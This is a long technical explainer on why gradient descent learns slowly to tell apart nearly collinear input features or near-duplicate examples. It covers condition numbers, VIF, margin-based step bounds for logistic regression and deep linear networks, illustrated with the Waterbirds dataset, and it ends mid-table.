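# How gradient descent learns to tell nearly identical input features apart

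## Two almost identical input features and what it means to tell them apart

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks. It measures how wrong a model's predictions are, changes each of the model's adjustable numbers (its weights) a little to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A list of input features, such as the brightness of a pixel or a patient's age, describes each training example. Often two features move together almost perfectly. Statisticians call such features collinear, and have long known that it is hard to divide an effect between them in a regression. Gradient descent adds another difficulty, because it learns what sets the two features apart more slowly than what they share. A model can therefore be right on almost every training example while relying on the wrong feature.

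In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, for example, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The correct label depends only on the bird, but a rule that uses only the background gets 95% of the training images right.

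*Mind the GAP* (2024), a later paper that uses the same images, gives the exact counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. If +1 and −1 stand for the two kinds of bird and the two kinds of background, the correlation between bird and background is about 0.87. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the correlation is zero and the background rule gets exactly half of the images right.

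Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on this data. After a single pass through the training images its average test accuracy, weighted to the training proportions, was already 93.8%, but on the worst of the four bird-and-background combinations it was 6.7%. After 300 passes the two figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. So the first pass produced nearly all of the average accuracy, and the other 299 went mostly into the images where bird and background disagree. (Some of the early gap may have another cause. Fewer than a quarter of the training birds are waterbirds, and a network early in training tends to favour the commoner class.)

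Those few disagreeing images have a large effect on accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained the same type of network with and without the 240 training images that break the pattern. It classified 93.6% of the test images correctly when trained with them and 68.4% when trained without them. The lower figure is still above the 50% that a rule based only on the background would score, so the network trained without them had also learned something about the bird.

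Waterbirds combines two difficulties, though. The background is correlated with the bird, and, as Roder and Schweighofer point out, it is often also the simpler and larger part of the picture. The effect of correlation alone is easier to see with two features that are equally easy to learn.

### A regression with two features

In *A Toy Model*, a chapter of lecture notes on how neural networks train, Grosse recommends checking whether a puzzling behaviour in a network also happens in linear regression, where algebra can be used to explain it. The behaviour described in this report, learning to tell nearly identical input features apart, does happen in linear regression.

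A linear model with two inputs predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, where w1 and w2 are its weights. Suppose x1 and x2 each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ measures their similarity. The target is y = x1, so the correct weights are (1, 0). The second feature, x2, is nearly a copy of x1 but has no influence on the target. Where the example needs a number, it uses ρ = 0.99. The difference x1 − x2 then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with 1 for each feature.

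The loss is half the mean squared error: take the prediction minus the target, square it, average over the examples and halve. (The half only cancels a 2 that appears in the derivative.) The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each weight. Every step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number called the step size, η:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

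What the gradient looks like depends on the covariance matrix of the inputs, written Σ. For features with mean 0 this is a square table whose entries are the average products of each pair of features. Here it has 1 in both diagonal places and ρ in the other two. Write e for the error in the weights, that is, the current weights minus (1, 0). Then

loss = ½ eᵀΣe = ½ (e1² + e2² + 2ρ·e1·e2), and gradient = Σe.

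The matrix Σ therefore determines how strongly gradient descent corrects an error in the weights, and the correction is much stronger for some errors than for others. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Multiplying Σ by (1, 1) gives (1+ρ, 1+ρ), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1+ρ. Multiplying Σ by (1, −1) gives (1−ρ, −(1−ρ)), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1−ρ. Scaled to length 1, these are the common direction (1, 1)/√2, which responds to what the two features share, and the difference direction (1, −1)/√2, which responds only to how they differ.

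Each eigenvalue is also both the variance of the data and the curvature of the loss along its direction. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla derived this for a single linear unit in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, where they showed that the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Correlation between inputs rotates the principal axes of the loss away from the individual weights, so gradient descent works separately on the sum and the difference of the weights of x1 and x2 rather than on each weight.

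At ρ = 0.99 the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01. The loss forms a long valley, steep across and almost flat along the floor, and gradient descent learns each direction at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. The usual summary of the imbalance is the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest:

κ = (1+ρ)/(1−ρ)

Uncorrelated features give κ = 1, the ideal case, and κ rises to 19 at a correlation of 0.9, 199 at 0.99 and 1,999 at 0.999. The bird and the background in Waterbirds would give a κ of about 14 if the network's only inputs were one number for each, which they are not.

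At ρ = 1 the smaller eigenvalue is zero and κ is infinite. The gradient then has no component in the difference direction, and as Grosse shows, the weights never move from their starting value along such a direction. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a rough counterpart in an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it at test time, the agent generally ran past it to the end. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. An agent that learns from rewards is very different from a two-weight regression, and the algebra above does not predict the 2%. But it suggests why a few exceptions can matter so much, since they provide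 a weak signal for telling the two features apart where there was none before.

### Similar features and similar examples

The training data can be viewed as a table with one row for each example and one column for each feature. The similar features discussed so far, x1 and x2, are columns whose values rise and fall together. Rows can also be similar. For example, two photographs of the same stretch of lake can match in nearly every pixel but have different correct labels, because one shows a small gull and the other a small sparrow.

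Similar columns make it unclear which feature should get the weight, whereas similar rows require the model to give clearly different outputs for almost the same input. A large table can have either problem without the other. Two columns out of thousands can be near-copies while the other columns keep every pair of rows well apart, and two near-duplicate photographs among thousands barely change the correlation between any two features.

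The algebra, however, is the same. For rows, the relevant matrix is the Gram matrix, which holds the inner product of every pair of examples. (If X is the table, the Gram matrix is XXᵀ, while the covariance matrix is XᵀX divided by the number of rows.) Two examples of length 1 at an angle θ to each other have inner product cos θ. Their Gram matrix has 1 on the diagonal and cos θ off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 + cos θ and 1 − cos θ, with cos θ in place of ρ. In both cases, one eigenvalue is small because the difference between the two columns, or the two rows, is small, and gradient descent has to learn the distinction from that difference.

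For a small angle θ in radians, cos θ is approximately 1 − θ²/2, so the small eigenvalue, 1 − cos θ, is about θ²/2. Halving the angle therefore divides the eigenvalue by about four. At θ = 0.1, or 5.7 degrees, the exact value is 0.004996 and the approximation gives 0.005. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to about 8 degrees, so two inputs 8 degrees apart are as badly conditioned as two features with a correlation of 0.99.

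One such pair is enough to make the Gram matrix of a whole dataset ill-conditioned, however well separated the other rows are. Liu and Hui (2023), in *ReLU soothes the NTK condition number and accelerates optimization*, proved that if two rows of a table meet at a small angle φ, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is at most of order φ², and its condition number κ is at least of order 1/φ². The result assumes linearly independent rows of comparable length and more columns than rows. Liu and Hui remark that large datasets usually contain a pair of very similar inputs.

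### Three measures of error

Whether a model has told x1 and x2 apart depends on which of three quantities we measure. The weight error is the squared distance between the current weights and the correct ones, (1, 0). The training loss is the loss on data like the training data, where x1 and x2 have correlation ρ. The decorrelated loss is the loss on test data where x1 and x2 still have variance 1 but vary independently, so confusing them makes the model less accurate.

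With both weights at zero, the model always predicts 0 and misses by x1, which has variance 1. The loss is half the variance of the miss, so it is 0.5 on either kind of data. With weights of (½, ½), the model predicts the average of the two features and misses by (x2 − x1)/2. On data with correlation ρ, this miss has variance (1−ρ)/2, which is 0.005 at ρ = 0.99, so the loss is 0.0025. On decorrelated data, the variance is ½ and the loss is 0.25.

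| Weights | Weight error | Training loss (ρ = 0.99) | Decorrelated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): predict nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (½, ½): average the features | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1): use only the wrong feature | 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| (1, 0): correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the weights from (0, 0) to (½, ½) removes 99.5% of the training loss but only half of the decorrelated loss. The correct answer (1, 0) is the sum of ½(1, 1) and ½(1, −1), so a model at (½, ½) has learned the common direction completely and the difference direction not at all. Gradient descent gets very close to this point almost at once. Its first step from zero is η × (1, ρ), which raises both weights nearly equally, and with η = 0.5 that step lands on (0.5, 0.495).

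The training loss is even more misleading in the row for (0, 1). This model ignores x1 altogether and still removes 98% of the training loss, but on decorrelated data its loss is twice that of a model that always predicts zero.

In this regression the decorrelated loss is always half the weight error, so either can be computed from the other. In a network with hidden layers, no single weight belongs to the bird or to the background, so distance from the "correct" weights has no clear meaning. One can still measure the loss on decorrelated data if such data exist, and tests for shortcut use build on that, but often there are no such data. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the Waterbirds test set because they assembled the images themselves, but they could not produce extra examples of the rare combinations for the other two datasets they studied.

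How much the remaining 0.25 matters depends on where the model will be used. If x1 and x2 stay correlated at 0.99 permanently, a loss of 0.0025 may be acceptable, and there is little reason to train further. If the correlation can break, we need to know how long gradient descent must run before the weights leave the neighbourhood of (½, ½) and approach (1, 0), and how many examples that takes when the targets are noisy and the two features rarely differ by much. We also need to know how much error remains on each of the three measures when training stops or the examples run out.

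## Measuring the similarity and predicting the training time of a linear model

The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix determine how long gradient descent takes to get from near (½, ½) to (1, 0), and we can compute them from the data before training starts.

The first step is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix into the correlation matrix. Two features with a correlation of 0.99 are then easy to spot. But a feature can be nearly redundant without closely resembling any other single feature. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, and x3 = (x1 + x2)/√2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then x3 has a correlation of 0.70 with each of x1 and x2. The correlation matrix of all three has eigenvalues 1.995, 1 and 0.005, so its condition number κ is about 402, twice the value for two features correlated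 at 0.99. Checking each pair separately would miss this, because two features correlated at 0.70 have a κ below 6.

The variance inflation factor (VIF), a standard diagnostic in statistics, does catch this case. To compute it for one feature, regress that feature on all the others and find R², the share of its variance that they explain. Then

VIF = 1/(1 − R²).

The variance inflation factor (VIF) gets its name from ordinary regression, where a feature's correlation with the other features multiplies the variance of its estimated weight by this factor. In the example, x1 and x2 together explain about 99% of the variance in x3, so x3 has a VIF of 101. x1 and x2 each have a VIF of 51. With only two features, R² equals ρ², so a correlation of 0.99 gives a VIF of about 50. Common rules of thumb treat a VIF above 5 or 10 as high. For two features, a VIF of 10 corresponds to a correlation of 0.95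 and a κ of 38.

The VIFs are the diagonal entries of the inverse correlation matrix. With d features, the largest VIF therefore lies between 1/(d·λmin) and 1/λmin, where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, so the largest VIF is huge when λmin is tiny, and vice versa. The eigenvector for λmin also gives the combination of features that hardly varies, which the VIFs don't. For the three features above, this eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, −√2), and x1 + x2 − √2·x3 is almost constant.

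A low VIF does not guarantee fast training, though. *The effect of correlated input data on the dynamics of learning* (Halkjær and Winther, 1996) analyses N inputs with the same mean m, variance v and pairwise correlation c. When examples are plentiful, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is roughly N(m² + vc)/(v(1 − c)), which grows in proportion to the number of inputs. For example, if 1,000 standardised features all have pairwise correlations of 0.5, each has a VIF of about 2, which no rule of thumb would flag. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.5, well above zero, but the largest is 500.5, so κ is 1,001. Although no feature is a near-copy of another, training is slow because the loss is so steep along the direction they all share that gradient descent has to take small steps. It is therefore worth computing both the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

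Standardising is the right way to measure similarity, but gradient descent works on the inputs as the model receives them. If x1 and x2 have unit variance and both have mean m, every entry of their second-moment matrix grows by m². The larger eigenvalue rises from 1 + ρ to 1 + ρ + 2m², while the smaller one stays at 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.99, a mean of 3 raises κ, the ratio of the larger eigenvalue to the smaller, from 199 to 1,999, so centring the inputs is usually the first remedy to try.

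A small dataset can also have a large κ when the features are independent. Le Cun and colleagues found that, for a large number of independent inputs with α examples per input, the eigenvalues lie between (1 − √α)²/α and (1 + √α)²/α times the variance. κ is therefore about 9 with four examples per input and about 480 with 1.2, whereas it would be 1 with unlimited data. The high κ slows training on those examples, but it is not evidence that the features are similar.

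### The same measurement in a network

The Gauss-Newton matrix of a network is the average, over the examples, of the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights times its own transpose. In a linear model this gradient is the input, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is Σ.

*Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (Zhao, Singh and Lucchi, 2024) relates this matrix to the curvature of the loss. With a squared loss, the matrix of second derivatives is the Gauss-Newton matrix plus a term that depends on the remaining prediction errors. This term becomes negligible as the network fits its data. In very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models, it stays small throughout training.

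The Gauss-Newton matrix of a network with millions of weights is far too large to store, but it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a much smaller matrix, the neural tangent kernel, divided by the number of examples. The kernel holds the inner products between the gradients at different examples, and it is related to the Gauss-Newton matrix as the Gram matrix is to the covariance matrix. A few hundred examples are enough to compute a useful version of it. The cosine between two of the gradients also measures how similar the two inputs are for training, which may differ a good deal from how similar their pixels are.

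Networks differ from the linear case in two ways. Many eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix are exactly zero, so Zhao and colleagues calculate the condition number κ by dividing the largest eigenvalue by the smallest non-zero one, reasoning that gradient descent effectively does not move in the zero directions. The matrix also changes as the weights change, so a κ measured at the start predicts only the early part of training. In one demonstration, they removed some of the weights from ResNet20, a small image network, before training it on 1,000 images. The sparser networks had a higher κ and trained more slowly. *Ill-conditioning in neural network training problems*, from 1993, had already reported that high condition numbers are quite common in feedforward networks.

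### From eigenvalues to step counts

For a linear model the eigenvalues give the whole course of training. Since the gradient is Σe, one step turns the error e in the weights into e − ηΣe. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, and after t steps

error in the direction = (1 − ηλ)^t × starting error.

Le Cun and colleagues describe how the step size affects the error. With a step size below 1/λ, the error shrinks steadily, and at exactly 1/λ it vanishes in one step. Between 1/λ and 2/λ, every step overshoots, so the error changes sign each time but still shrinks. Above 2/λ, the error grows without limit.

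Gradient descent uses the same step size η in every direction. In the two-feature regression at ρ = 0.99, the difference direction converges for any η below 200, but the common direction diverges once η exceeds 2/(1+ρ), which is about 1.005. The difference direction is therefore slow only because the common direction limits the step size. If the difference direction's eigenvalue of 0.01 were the only one, gradient descent with a step size of 100 would converge in one step.

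A natural choice is η = 1/(1+ρ). The first step then removes the whole error in the common direction, and every step multiplies the error in the difference direction by 1 − 1/κ. To shrink that error to a fraction ε of its starting value takes

ln(1/ε) / (−ln(1 − 1/κ)) ≈ κ ln(1/ε) steps.

For a hundredfold reduction at ρ = 0.99 this comes to 914 steps.

Step size 1 does better. It multiplies the error in the common direction by −ρ and the error in the difference direction by ρ, so both shrink at the same rate. The constant step size with the fastest guaranteed rate is 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues, a general rule that Zhao and colleagues restate. That sum is 2 here, so the best constant step size is 1. Each step then multiplies the size of the error by (κ−1)/(κ+1), which equals ρ for two features. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes ln(100)/(−ln ρ) steps,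 or about 458 at ρ = 0.99 and 4,603 at ρ = 0.999.

| Similarity ρ | VIF | κ | Steps at η = 1/(1+ρ) | Steps at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 19 | 85 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 199 | 914 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1,999 | 9,203 | 4,603 |

The step counts are for reducing the distance from the correct value a hundredfold. The weight error is a squared distance, so it falls ten-thousandfold over the same steps. For very similar features, the count is nearly proportional to 1/(1−ρ), so halving the gap between ρ and 1 roughly doubles the training time. The three features need about 1,850 steps when η is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, even though their pairwise correlations are at most 0.70.

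Tuning the step size on the training loss of a few hundred steps would select η = 1/(1+ρ), even though η = 1 separates the features faster. With ρ = 0.99 and weights starting at zero, the first step with η = 1 moves the weights to (1, 0.99) and reduces the training loss only from 0.5 to 0.49, while the first step with η = 1/(1+ρ) reduces it to about 0.0025. From about step 70 onwards, η = 1 gives the lower decorrelated loss (the loss on data where the two features vary independently), but it gives the lower training loss only after about 530 steps.

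Le Cun and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a single linear unit with 100 independent inputs, measuring how much training it took to reduce the loss to 0.001. Since each pass over a larger dataset takes more computation, they multiplied κ by the number of examples per input. In theory, the computation needed for training is then infinite at one example per input and lowest at 5.8. In the simulations, it peaked at one example per input and was lowest between four and five. This is reasonable agreement, since the prediction assumes an unlimited number of inputs and uses only the extreme eigenvalues.

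### Why the training loss hardly changes

A direction with a small eigenvalue is slow to learn, but it also contributes little to the training loss. The balance between these two effects is easiest to work out under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, where time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The error in a direction with eigenvalue λ then decays as exp(−λt). If training starts from zero and the correct weights have component w in that direction, the direction still adds

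½ λ w² exp(−2λt)

to the training loss at time t. For λ near zero this is small because the factor λ is small. For large λ it is small because the exponential has already wiped it out. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero puts the maximum at λ = 1/(2t), where the contribution is w²/(4et), with e ≈ 2.718. It can never be larger than that.

In the two-feature regression the difference direction has λ = 1 − ρ and w² = ½. The similarity that hurts the training loss most is therefore ρ = 1 − 1/(2t), which depends on when training stops: 0.9 at t = 5, 0.99 at t = 50 and 0.999 at t = 500. At t = 50, or 100 steps with η = 0.5, the losses are roughly these:

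| Similarity ρ | Training loss at t = 50 | Decorrelated loss at t = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.99 | 0.00092 | 0.092 |
| 0.999 | 0.00023 | 0.23 |

Raising the similarity between the features from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the training loss four times smaller but the decorrelated loss two and a half times larger. The second run therefore looks better by training loss, even though its model has hardly begun to tell the features apart.

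Once gradient descent has learned the common direction, the decorrelated loss equals the training loss divided by 1 − ρ. If training stops when the training loss reaches 0.001, the decorrelated loss is still 0.1 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.999, the training loss is already below 0.001 when the weights reach (½, ½), so training stops with a decorrelated loss of about 0.25. When the targets are noisy, random variation in the training loss can easily hide differences this small.

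Summing the bound over all directions shows that the training loss at time t is at most the squared length of the correct weight vector divided by 4et. This holds for any number of features and any correlations between them, so a training loss that falls at least as fast as 1/t is not evidence that the model has separated similar features.

### An experiment on medical data

Halkjær and Winther tested their predictions on a real diagnosis problem, using measurements of glucose metabolism in 40 brain regions of 85 patients, 37 HIV-positive and 48 HIV-negative. They trained a single unit with an S-shaped output by gradient descent and stopped as soon as it classified all 85 patients correctly. They repeated this with several versions of the inputs and compared the number of iterations with the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue.

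| Inputs | Eigenvalue ratio | Iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 161,190 | not finished after 1,000 |
| Mean of each region subtracted | 3,330 | 300 |
| Mean of each patient subtracted as well, and kept as an extra input | 237 | 50 |
| Rotated onto the eigenvectors | 3,330 | 630 |
| Rotated and rescaled to equal variance | 1 | 7 |

Subtracting the non-zero means made the ratio 48 times smaller, so most of the ratio in the raw data came from those means. The remaining ratio of 3,330 is far too large to be explained by the small sample. Le Cun and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of about 29 for 40 independent inputs and 85 examples, so the brain regions are strongly correlated.

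The eigenvalue ratio ranks the versions correctly but predicts the exact number of iterations poorly. Two versions with the same ratio of 3,330 took 300 and 630 iterations. Rotation alone does not change the course of gradient descent, so the difference presumably comes from the starting weights or step sizes. The iteration counts are also far below the ratios. Halkjær and Winther stopped training when every prediction had the right sign, which can happen long before the slowest direction has converged. A squared loss, by contrast, is small only when the predictions are close to their targets.

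### Classification and the margin

For a classifier that only has to get the sign right, the relevant measure is the margin γ. A weight vector of length 1 gets a training example right when its output times the correct label, +1 or −1, is positive. The smallest of these products over the training set measures how well the weight vector does on its hardest example, and γ is the largest value this smallest product can take over all weight vectors of length 1. If γ is positive, some linear classifier gets every training example right, and the data are called linearly separable.

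Suppose two inputs a and b have length 1, a small angle θ between them, and opposite labels. They could represent a gull and a sparrow on the same stretch of lake. The best weight vector of length 1 points along a − b and gives outputs of sin(θ/2) and −sin(θ/2), so the margin γ is sin(θ/2), or about θ/2.

The oldest result relating training time to the margin γ concerns the perceptron, a 1958 algorithm that goes through the examples one at a time and adds label × input to the weights after each mistake. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a short version of Novikoff's 1962 proof that the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² updates when no input is longer than 1. Each update increases the weights' component along the best direction by at least γ, so after M updates the weight vector is at least Mγ long. But updates happen only when the output has the wrong sign or is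 zero, so each one adds at most 1 to the squared length, and the weight vector is at most √M long. Therefore Mγ ≤ √M, which means M is at most 1/γ².

For the pair a and b, the bound is 1/sin²(θ/2), or about 4/θ². It allows 400 updates at θ = 0.1 and 200 at a cosine of 0.99. It equals κ + 1, where κ is the condition number of the pair's Gram matrix. But this is the worst case over all datasets with that margin. On a and b alone, starting from zero, the perceptron needs only two updates. The first sets the weights to a, and the second sets them to a − b, which classifies both correctly. A close pair with opposite labels can lead to a long run only if other examples pull the weights in other directions.

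Logistic regression behaves similarly. Its loss for an example is ln(1 + exp(−label × output)), which approaches zero as the output grows in the right direction but never reaches it. On the pair a and b at a cosine of 0.99, the first step of gradient descent from zero gives both outputs the right sign. With step size 1, however, the outputs are only ±0.0025, a predicted probability of 50.06% for the correct label, and almost any other influence on the weights would flip the signs. Reaching a loss of 0.01 at this step size takes about 20,600 steps. A single step of size 10,000 would give outputs of ±25 and a loss close to zero. In linear regression, a step that large would make the weights diverge, because the gradient grows with the error. The gradient of the logistic loss can never be longer than the longest input, so a bad step cannot lead to ever larger ones.

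This pair is unusually easy because a and b affect the weights equally strongly. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) examines an uneven pair in which one input is about twice as long as the other and the angle between them is about 3γ. It proves that if the step size is small enough that the loss never rises, the loss after t steps is at least a constant divided by t. It also shows that on any separable dataset, a larger step size makes the loss oscillate at first. The number of steps this lasts is at most about 60/γ² times the step size or the number of examples, whichever is greater. The loss then falls steadily, and faster than with small steps. If the step size is proportional to the total number of steps T, the final loss is of order 1/(γ⁴T²), apart from logarithmic factors.

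The oscillation delays training less if the step size adapts to the loss. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) set the step size to roughly a large constant divided by the current loss, so the steps grow as the loss shrinks. After 1/γ² steps, the average of all the weight vectors so far has an arbitrarily small loss if the constant is large enough. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column evaluates each formula for a pair with a cosine of 0.99, where 1/γ² = 200, and a target loss ε of 0.01.

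| Step size | Steps to reach loss ε | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small, constant | 1/(γ²ε) | 20,000 |
| Large, constant (Wu and colleagues) | 1/(γ²√ε) | 2,000 |
| Small, adaptive | ln(1/ε)/γ² | 920 |
| Large, adaptive (Zhang and colleagues) | 1/γ² | 200 |

Every row contains 1/γ², so halving the angle between two inputs with opposite labels quadruples all four figures. Zhang and colleagues prove that any method based on full-dataset gradients needs at least 1/(30γ²) steps on some datasets, but only if the number of examples is enormous (about 2⁵³ at this margin). A faster method remains possible for datasets of ordinary size, and known guarantees for momentum depend on 1/γ instead of 1/γ². Zhang and colleagues also state that adaptive steps lose their advantage if the loss is never allowed to rise. Their printed example, a symmetric pair, does not support this because one arbitrarily large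 step solves it, but their proof works for the uneven pair of Wu and colleagues.

However, requiring that the loss never rise need not slow training much. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proposes a step-size rule under which the loss falls at every step and converges exponentially fast. A large constant step size also speeds up training if a penalty on large weights gives the loss a finite minimum. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) show in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* that it cuts the number of steps from order κ to order √κ, where κ is the condition number of the penalised loss.

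### What happens when the steps are very large

*From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm* (Tyurin, 2024) explains why logistic regression can be trained with very large steps. As the step size goes to infinity, gradient descent turns into a version of the perceptron that updates on all misclassified examples at once. This version needs at most n/γ² updates on n examples of length at most 1. The extra factor n appears because each step averages over the whole dataset, so a single misclassified example contributes only 1/n of its full correction. Dividing by the number of misclassified examples instead of by n removes that factor.

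Tyurin also trained logistic regression models on pairs of classes from four image collections, with step sizes from 0.001 to 100. Models trained with larger step sizes reached perfect training accuracy sooner, but had higher losses before they did. Training loss is not a good measure of progress towards separation in either regression or classification. It can be low when a regression model has not separated two features, and high just before a classifier separates all the examples.

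For data with two features, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, found that the oscillation ends after about n/γ + 1/γ² steps, however large the step size, and that some datasets do take that long. Every time the weights jump from one side of the low-loss region to the other, their component along the best direction grows by a factor of at least 1 + γ², so the jumps soon have to stop. The n/γ term comes from a dataset in which a single short example pulls against n − 1 identical long ones. The first step fits the long examples, and the short one then has to pull the weights back, but its gradient is scaled by 1/n at each step. With 1,000 examples and the margin from the table, n/γ is about 14,000 and 1/γ² only 200, so the rarity of the short example matters much more than the small margin. A dataset like Waterbirds, in which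 only 240 training images break the link between bird and background, probably resembles this case more than it resembles a pair of near-duplicate photographs.

Crawshaw and Liu conjectured that the same limit holds with more than two features. Wen, Wen and Teng (October 2026) disproved this in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*. With n examples and d features, the longest possible oscillation grows like a power of the logarithm of the step size, where the exponent is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2. With two examples the exponent is zero, so at a given margin two similar inputs alone cannot cause a delay that grows with the step size. With at least three examples and three features, one example can stop mattering and then matter again many times as the others move the weights. The loss can keep oscillating even after every example is classified correctly.

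Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, independently found an upper limit that is also a power of the logarithm. The exponent depends on the margin and can reach the hundreds for very similar inputs in many dimensions, so the guarantee is of little practical use in those cases. Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, keep the dataset fixed. For two classes, their result means that about 2n/γ² steps are enough to reach any target loss, provided the step size exceeds a threshold that depends on the data. This is compatible with the result of Wen and colleagues, which allows a different worst-case dataset for each step size.

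All these rates depend on the margin, which measures how close examples with opposite labels are, but it can completely fail to reflect that two features are nearly identical. Suppose x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1, the label is x1, and the two features agree in 99.5% of the examples, so their correlation is 0.99. After multiplying each input by its label and scaling it to length 1, only two distinct examples remain: (1, 1)/√2 where the features agree and (1, −1)/√2 for the exceptions, where they differ. These are at right angles, so the margin is 1/√2, about 0.71, however rare the exceptions are. Yet with small steps, gradient descent takes 199 times as long to reach a given loss on the exceptions as on the other examples. This factor is the ratio of the two frequencies, 0.995 to 0.005, and equals κ.

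Very large steps would remove this delay. Gong and Li prove that once the margin is at least 1/√2, the loss never rises at any step size, and a single step of size 64n² or more brings it below 1 divided by the step size. But the guarantee requires separable data, so it can fail if even one exception has the wrong label. Gong and Li note that on data that are not separable, gradient descent with large steps can cycle instead of converging. Even on separable data, Wu and colleagues could not show that the classifier found with very large steps has a good margin, so it may classify every training example correctly but mislabel a similar new one.

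## How extra linear layers change the timing

Most networks have several layers of weights. The simplest way to see how this affects training time is to stack linear layers with no nonlinearity between them. With two layers, the first multiplies the input x by a matrix W1 and the second multiplies the result by W2, so the output is W2W1x. The product W2W1 is a single matrix, so the network can only compute what a one-layer linear model can.

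The two-layer network learns differently from the one-layer model because gradient descent changes W1 and W2 rather than their product, and the gradient for each layer contains the other layer as a factor. How fast the network learns therefore depends on how large its weights already are. If both layers start at zero, both gradients are zero and training never starts, whereas the one-layer model can learn from zero weights.

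### One direction with two layers

Take a single input direction with variance λ, and let w be the correct weight along it. A two-layer network represents this weight as a product u = ab, with a in the first layer and b in the second, and its loss is ½λ(ab − w)². Under gradient flow, each factor moves down its own slope:

da/dt = b(s − λu) and db/dt = a(s − λu), where s = λw.

The quantity s is the covariance between the input along this direction and the target. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − λu). If a and b start equal they stay equal, so a² + b² is 2u, and

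du/dt = 2u(s − λu).

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) gives a full derivation from the two weight matrices. With one layer the equation would be du/dt = s − λu, so the extra layer contributes the factor 2u. This factor makes learning start slowly, however large the error is. Learning speeds up until u reaches half of w and then slows down, so the learning curve is S-shaped.

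Integrating the equation gives the time to get from a starting value u0 to a later value u1:

t = 1/(2s) × ln[ u1(w − u0) / (u0(w − u1)) ].

At ρ = 0.99 the difference direction has λ = 0.01. Suppose the correct weight is w = 1, as it is when the network has two outputs and must reproduce both x1 and x2. A one-layer model starting from zero reaches 99% of this weight after ln(100)/0.01, or about 460 time units (one time unit is one step at step size 1). A two-layer network starting at u0 = 0.0001 reaches 1% at about time 231, 50% at 460 and 99% at 690.

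With the extra layer, learning time still depends on similarity. Since s = (1 − ρ)w, the whole expression is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), so raising ρ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the time from 690 units to 6,900. The extra layer adds a delay that grows with the logarithm of 1/u0. At ρ = 0.99, each tenfold reduction in u0 adds ln(10)/(2s), or 115 time units. With u0 = 0.01, the two-layer network takes about 460 units, the same as one layer. With a larger u0 it is faster than one layer, because close to the correct weight both factors move and u converges at the rate 2λw instead of λ.

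Jarvis and colleagues say that the variance of the input affects where the weight ends up but not the time course. Apart from a logarithm, this holds when s is fixed. But for two similar features with fixed correct weights, a small variance along the difference direction makes s small, and s determines how long learning takes.

### The stable step size shrinks with depth

The two models cannot take equally large steps, so comparing them in time units is not fair. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) calculated that the largest curvature of the loss is L·σ^(2−2/L) at the minimum where all layers are equally large, where L is the number of layers and σ is the largest correct weight. Their calculation uses λ = 1 in every direction. With σ = 1, going from one layer to two doubles the largest curvature and so halves the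 largest stable step.

In the network that reproduces x1 and x2, the common direction limits the step size, and its curvature also doubles, from 1.99 with one layer to 3.98 with two. The table uses a step size of 1 divided by the largest curvature and a starting product of 0.0001 (zero for one layer).

| Layers of weights | Time units to reach 99% | Largest curvature | Steps |
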